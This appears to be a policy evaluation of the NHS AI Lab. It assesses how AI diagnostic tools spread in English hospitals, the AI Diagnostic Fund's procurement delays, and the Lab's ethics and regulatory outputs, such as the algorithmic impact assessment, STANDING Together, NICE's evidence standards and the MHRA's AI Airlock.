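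It would also be unfair to expect every funded product to spread. Much of the AI Award paid for research and development, and many early ideas can be expected to fail. Five years is a short time to develop a product, test it and get it into hospitals across the country. This is a good defence of the projects in the first two phases, but a weaker one of Phase 4, whose products were already fairly mature, and of a programme whose first official objective was to speed up deployment.

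Some tools did spread. Veye Lung Nodules was in use in 40 NHS hospitals by 2023. According to the trade outlet Computer Weekly, the NHS deployed the diagnostic tool behind the £44 million savings estimate across a whole region. Stroke software spread the furthest. Figures in the study by Nagaratnam and colleagues imply that roughly 82 of the 107 hospitals in England that admit stroke patients were using some form of stroke AI by early 2023.

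It is unclear how much of this was the Lab's doing. Some hospitals the researchers interviewed in 2022 had been using Veye for more than five years, so they had it well before the award. Most of the stroke hospitals were outside the evaluation, and some may have bought rival products. Still, stroke AI spread from 6% to 69% of the hospitals outside the evaluation in about three years, which shows that the NHS can adopt AI quickly in some circumstances, even during a pandemic.

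### A second attempt: the AI Diagnostic Fund

In mid-2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to groups of hospitals to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. It covered 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. The ministry counted the fund as part of the Lab, although a different team ran it, so it is a fair test of whether anyone had learned from the AI Award.

It was better designed than the AI Award in several ways. The money went to the NHS, whereas companies had led the AI Award projects. Regional imaging networks, which coordinate scanning across several trusts, chose the products, so individual trusts did not have to run their own competitions. Suppliers first had to get onto a national approved list. NHS England provided a template for the specification, met the networks every week, and would not release the money without measurements from before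 the AI arrived.

Deployment was still late. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied 10 of the networks using 51 interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents. A later, fuller report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), covers the same period.

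| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use in patient care | December 2023 | April 2024 |
| Trusts using the tools | 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

Buying as a group saved trusts some work but also created new work. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some panel members did not feel they knew enough about AI to tell them apart. Only two of the sixteen competing suppliers won. Losing suppliers questioned the decisions, in some cases with legal challenges. The networks could choose a product but could not sign contracts for their trusts, which added weeks of delay.

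After that, each trust had to complete its own safety and data-protection approvals, often on its own forms. Staff usually had to connect the software to each trust's imaging system separately. One network avoided this repetition because it had already moved its trusts onto the same system, which supports the advice to put infrastructure first. Trusts with a dedicated project manager also coped better than those that left the work to busy clinicians.

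Ramsay and colleagues found that seven networks struggled to supply the "before" measurements quickly, often because the data were in separate systems. By the time of the fuller report, eight of the 11 networks then in the programme had submitted them, a clear improvement on the AI Award.

The pandemic is also a weaker explanation for the slow spread because the fund, which started in 2023, still ran into slow contracts, incompatible IT and separate local approvals. NHS England had made it easier to choose a product, but it left most of the work inside hospitals unchanged and allowed about six months for all of it. Even so, about two-thirds of the trusts were using the tools by June 2025, a better result than the companies in Patil and Stavropoulou's study reported.

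No one has yet tested whether hospitals will pay for such tools themselves. The fund provided an average of about £318,000 per trust, and Ramsay and colleagues warn that their lessons may not apply where hospitals have to buy AI without such help. The government has since chosen to keep paying, pledging £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health News.

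Officials present the fund as a success. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a Government Digital Service blog post, says the fund has supported "millions of scans" and helped to shorten the wait for results. It gives no figure for the time saved, and the number of scans measures use, not benefit to patients. The post also concedes that, across government, moving AI beyond pilots was slow and ran into procurement and data problems. It says officials will now back fewer and larger projects.

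The NHS is also rolling out the tools nationally before there is enough evidence to support them. In March 2026 Stavropoulou and colleagues cited NICE's conclusion that there was not enough evidence for the NHS to routinely use AI to check chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer in patients referred by GPs. At least four of the 10 networks planned to use their tools on scans requested by GPs. Ramsay and colleagues postponed studying the effects on patients and costs until a second phase of their research because the tools had arrived too late for the first.

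## What the ethics and regulatory work changed in the UK and abroad

The regulatory work that the Lab paid for included a website explaining the rules on health AI and a version of NICE's evidence standards that covers AI, both still online in 2026. The ethics programme produced a method for assessing a project's effects on people and the STANDING Together recommendations on the diversity of health data. There is little evidence that the ethics work changed decisions in the NHS, including the Lab's own funding decisions, and little evidence of adoption abroad.

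| Output | What the Lab did | Who used it | Position in 2026 | Decision it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Helped to design it | The Lab, in a trial | Programme over, no results reported | None shown |
| STANDING Together | Shared the cost | NHS trainers | Recommendations available, voluntary | None shown |
| AI and Digital Regulations Service | Funded and oversaw it | Developers and hospitals | Live | None shown, though regulators say they work together more easily |
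| AI version of NICE's evidence standards | Funded the update | NICE and evaluators | Online, voluntary | What evidence NICE recommends for AI products |

### An assessment without a platform

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body for AI and data, designed the algorithmic impact assessment with the Lab. The assessment is a structured review of whom an AI system may affect and how it may cause harm, done before the system is built or given data. Developers already had to consider safety and privacy. The institute also wanted them to consider wider effects, such as a product working less well for some patients, and to hear from the public while they could still change the design.

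The assessment was meant for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned store of NHS scans. According to NHS England's *AI Imaging*, the platform would extend the Lab's database of chest images from Covid-19 patients. Anyone who wanted the scans for research, or to train or test a product, would first have to complete an assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a guide for applicants, sets out seven steps:

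1. The project team spends three to five hours working out and writing up the best and worst cases, both when the system works and when it fails. It lists possible harms and judges how important, urgent, difficult and easy to detect each one is.
2. The team sends the completed form to the platform's Data Access Committee, which screens the application.
3. The Lab holds a workshop where patients and members of the public discuss the project. An NHS-appointed rapporteur reports on it to the committee.
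4. The team revises its form in light of the workshop.
5. The committee weighs the assessment with the rest of the application and decides whether to release the scans.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment if the application succeeded.
7. The team revisits it after two years, or sooner if the product changes substantially.

Without the committee's power to withhold data, a company could have filled in the form and ignored what patients told it. The workshop was a sensible check on the first step, which relies on developers to imagine the faults of their own product, but the Lab had to organise a separate event for every project. Publishing only successful assessments was also a weakness, because the public would not see the projects that had worried the committee most, though the committee could publish anonymous remarks about them. The institute itself wrote that the assessment was no "silver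 bullet" and did not replace medical device rules or data-protection checks.

The institute's researchers based the design on a literature review and 20 interviews. They told an audience at the technology trade body techUK that only Canada had used such assessments in practice, according to techUK's *Event round-up*. The institute modelled its questions partly on the Canadian government's online tool, so its design was new mostly in applying the idea to health care and adding the public workshop.

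It is doubtful whether anyone ever used the algorithmic impact assessment in earnest. The original agreement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), described what would happen "if the NHS AI Lab were to set up" the platform. In slides from October 2022, NHS AI Lab (2022) dated the start of a trial to that spring. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, labels the programme completed but still describes the assessment as "being trialled". It gives no results or number of applicants.

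No completed assessment is known, and there is no sign that the platform opened. The Lab may have tried the process on requests for the Covid-19 images without reporting the results. There is no known case of a developer changing a product, or of the committee refusing a request for data, because of an assessment. The institute expected its exercises to be useful elsewhere, but other organisations would need their own way of holding developers to account.

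The Lab also held a public dialogue with Sciencewise, a government-backed programme for such discussions, on who should get access to health data for AI. It put likely sceptics on the oversight group, including the British Medical Association and medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records. Participants were to help set the terms of a research competition on better ways of managing imaging data. NHS England links to the dialogue's final report but does not say whether the competition took place.

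### Work on racial and ethnic inequalities

In October 2021 the Lab and the Health Foundation gave two-year funding to four projects on AI and the health of minority ethnic groups. NHS England's *The AI Ethics Initiative* describes them:

- The University of Westminster studied a chatbot giving advice about sexually transmitted infections, with the aim of getting more people screened.
- Loughborough University used AI to investigate what contributes to harm in maternity care, particularly among Black mothers.
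- St George's and Moorfields hospitals tested whether software that detects diabetic eye disease works equally well for different groups.
- University Hospitals Birmingham led STANDING Together, which set out to write international standards for the data behind health AI.

The eye project had the most direct route to an NHS decision, because its results were meant to be ready before the national screening programme decided whether to buy such software. NHS England described the project before there were any results, so it is unclear whether the project affected that decision.

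STANDING Together began in 2021 as part of the Lab's ethics initiative, with money from the Lab and the Health Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI*. The project addressed the problem that an AI system trained on data that leaves out some groups could fail when doctors use it on those groups. In *Public members of STANDING Together reflect on their experience in developing standards*, the project's public members compared this to training a doctor who could diagnose pneumonia only in certain patients.

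According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *Making artificial intelligence more inclusive*, the team first checked how well existing datasets in five areas, including skin cancer, heart failure and Covid-19, reported diversity. It then interviewed people about why this information was often missing. The recommendations came out of a Delphi process, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds. 194 people from 25 countries considered 32 draft items in three online rounds and one meeting, which produced 29 recommendations. Under these, people who compile a dataset should describe who is in it and what its limits are, and developers should check how those limits might affect different groups.

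Most of the recommendations call for openness. A developer could follow them by stating plainly that a dataset contains hardly any Black patients, without making the dataset more diverse. This disclosure is still useful to a hospital choosing between products, provided the hospital reads the documentation and is in a position to turn products down. An earlier survey for the project found that experts wanted guidelines but disagreed about how to put them into practice.

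NHS England hoped that the standards would inform regulators and commissioners. So far, the clearest sign of uptake in the NHS is that the NHS Learning Hub offers them as a training resource, titled *STANdards for data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability*. There is no clear example of a British regulator requiring them or of a hospital rejecting a product because of them.

The Lab also joined two charitable funders in supporting the Oxford Internet Institute's study of tools for checking whether AI is fair and accountable. NHS England reports that the research found some leading methods for making image-reading AI fairer worked by making it perform worse. The researchers recommended ways to improve results without this "levelling down". They also planned a toolkit to help hospitals choose between tools for checking AI, but it is unknown whether hospitals have used it.

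### How little of this reached the AI Award

The AI Award took most of the Lab's money, so it was the obvious place to apply the ethics work. NHS England asked the Phase 4 evaluators to examine how patients' characteristics affected the results. Some planned to test whether the overall findings held for different groups, but NHS England concluded that "this was not done consistently". It recommended that future programmes consider making health inequalities a separate part of every evaluation.

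The conclusion rests mainly on evaluation plans, since most of the studies had no results yet. Some teams may have added the missing comparisons later, though this is hard if a study has not collected the right data or has too few patients from a particular group. Without those comparisons, a good average result could have hidden a poor one for some patients, and the buyers the evaluations were written for might not have known. The omission does not mean that any product harmed anyone.

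Timing partly excuses the Lab, which picked its first AI Award products in 2020, before it funded the inequalities projects or published the impact assessment. But the award continued until 2024, and ministers had talked about making algorithms fairer when they announced the Lab in 2019. The Lab also tied the impact assessment to imaging data. The institute's guide did not make the assessment a condition of an AI Award, so a company with its own data could apparently win a grant without completing one.

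Two of the Lab's partners criticised the wider field, though not the Lab specifically. The Health Foundation called existing ethics frameworks and guidance "insufficient" to ensure that AI in the health service serves the greater social good. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Access denied?* (2023), written after three years of work with the Health Foundation, set out five challenges in reducing inequalities in digital health care. NHS England came closest to replying when it recommended a separate inequalities test, accepting that a general instruction to evaluators was not enough.

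### One website for four rulebooks

A developer of health AI in England may have to deal with four national bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software. The Health Research Authority oversees research, NICE assesses clinical and cost effectiveness, and the Care Quality Commission regulates care providers. The Lab funded and oversaw a joint project to explain their requirements, according to the Health Research Authority's *Artificial intelligence and digital regulations service*. NICE's *Supporting innovation* gives the planned launch date as spring 2022.

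The AI and Digital Regulations Service has one route for developers and another for "adopters", meaning organisations that buy or use the technology. The developers' route covers the stages from an idea to a product ready for sale. Labels show which parts of the UK each piece of guidance covers. The service also includes case studies and a glossary. NHS England pointed evaluators to it if they were unsure whether their study needed research approval.

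When the AI and Digital Regulations Service launched, it could answer individual enquiries, according to NICE's *One stop shop for AI and digital regulations for health and social*. By 2026 it no longer gave direct advice and instead told users where to find support, according to its page *Using this service*. The page gives no reason for the change. Another page, *Understanding regulations of AI and digital technology in health and social care*, listed new articles as late as July 2026. The site still named the Lab as its funder a year after the Lab had closed, so it is unclear who pays for it now.

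Its main effect may have been on the regulators themselves. In a blog post for the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a policy manager at the Care Quality Commission described mapping the four bodies' duties as a "steep but necessary learning curve" and wrote that working together had made it easier to respond to government consultations on AI. This is an insider's account and gives no figures for the positive user feedback it mentions, but it is plausible.

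The service did not merge any approvals, and Mozaffar and colleagues found that responsibility for them was still divided in 2024 and 2025. Some people involved in AI programmes did not know about the evaluation processes. The Lab's policy was to create a joined-up service for both advice and approval. It achieved much of this for advice, but developers still have to satisfy each body separately.

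### NICE's evidence standards

The Lab's money had a more tangible effect on NICE's evidence standards framework, which describes the evidence that a digital health product should have. NICE wrote the first version before the Lab existed. The Lab then funded an update to cover AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *UK NICE updates its evidence standards framework for data-driven digital health technologies* (2022). Mozaffar and colleagues also report that the Lab supported this work. An academic group led by Imperial College did research for the update. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* records that the Lab was among those that commented on the update.

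The August 2022 version has 21 standards that cover a product from design to deployment. It added requirements for AI, including algorithms that adapt as they receive new data. NICE also identified a smaller set of standards for products entering use while researchers are still gathering evidence about them. That version was still online in May 2026.

The AI Award's evaluation lead worked with the framework, and evaluators used it when choosing an economic method if NICE was their main audience, though the earliest evaluators may have started with the previous version. Evaluators, companies and NICE still sometimes disagreed about how risky an administrative tool was, and so about which tier of the standards applied.

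NICE states that the standards are voluntary, so a hospital can buy a product that does not meet them. The standards also don't make evidence cheaper to produce. Mozaffar and colleagues write that NICE's insistence on robust evidence can slow adoption when the technology is changing quickly. That delay hurts companies, but the alternative is to ask hospitals to buy products with unproven benefits.

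### Later work by the medicines regulator

The MHRA has since set up the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies and regulators test how the rules apply to new products. The pilot ran from 2024 to March 2025 and accepted five of 40 applications, four of which finished, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). In the report's summary, the MHRA credits "the NHS" and the Department of Health and Social Care as partners but does not name the Lab, so it is unclear what, if anything, the Lab contributed.

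The Airlock has some similarities to the Lab's work. Its expert committee includes the MHRA's three partners in the regulations service: NICE, the Health Research Authority and the Care Quality Commission. The Lab and Health Education England had also warned in their research that clinicians who are short of time or experience may accept an AI recommendation uncritically. In the Airlock pilot, researchers monitored 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance at one, with fatigue and time pressure among the causes. But people running any health AI project would probably invite the same regulators and worry about the same problem, so these similarities are weak evidence of the Lab's influence.

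The Airlock has continued to grow. Its second phase took seven products from 51 applications, and the department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). In September 2025 the MHRA also launched a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. When the MHRA updated its Airlock report in July 2026, it still expected the commission's recommendations that year. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, has promised to act on them, according to Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*.

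Participants in the second phase most often asked for clearer guidance, which the Lab's regulations service was meant to provide. A website can explain existing rules, but some of the rules are unsettled. For example, the MHRA has yet to define how far a company may change an AI product after approval without a new assessment.

### Interest from other countries

STANDING Together has the best claim to international influence, since more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its recommendations. However, there is no clear example of a foreign regulator or health service making them a requirement.

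The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin used the impact assessment as an example in its article *World's first impact assessment tool*, which described the planned trial. The article also described the imaging platform as if it were already collecting scans, although the Ada Lovelace Institute's guide still called it "proposed". Because the assessment drew on the Canadian tool, it is better evidence of foreign influence on the Lab than of the Lab's influence abroad.

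Organisations that worked on the Edinburgh evaluation make the broadest claims. NHS Arden & GEM calls the Lab a "world first" programme that helped to make the NHS a "global leader", and the Usher Institute credits it with putting the UK "at the forefront". The Lab did bring an unusual range of work into one programme, but neither organisation supports its claim by comparing countries. The recognition described in NHS Arden & GEM's *International recognition for the NHS AI Lab evaluation* is the publication of a paper about the evaluation in an international journal. The paper may help other countries learn from the Lab, including from its mistakes, but its publication does not show that any of them has copied the Lab.

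The evaluators have since looked for ideas that England could use from abroad. For *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*, Cresswell, Mozaffar and colleagues (2026) consulted 50 people about AI in Catalonia, Norway, Queensland and Singapore. All four health systems treated AI as an extension of long-standing digital plans, whereas the Lab was a separate programme with an end date. In Norway, selected hospitals try tools first and others can then join the contracts, which would avoid some of the repeated buying that slowed AI in England. Even so, all four systems had many pilots but little system-wide use. They also serve far smaller populations, of about 5.5 to 8 million, so their methods might be harder to run in England.

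The study was not designed to trace the Lab's influence and cannot rule it out. It remains unclear whether the World Health Organization, the OECD or foreign governments have drawn on the Lab's methods.
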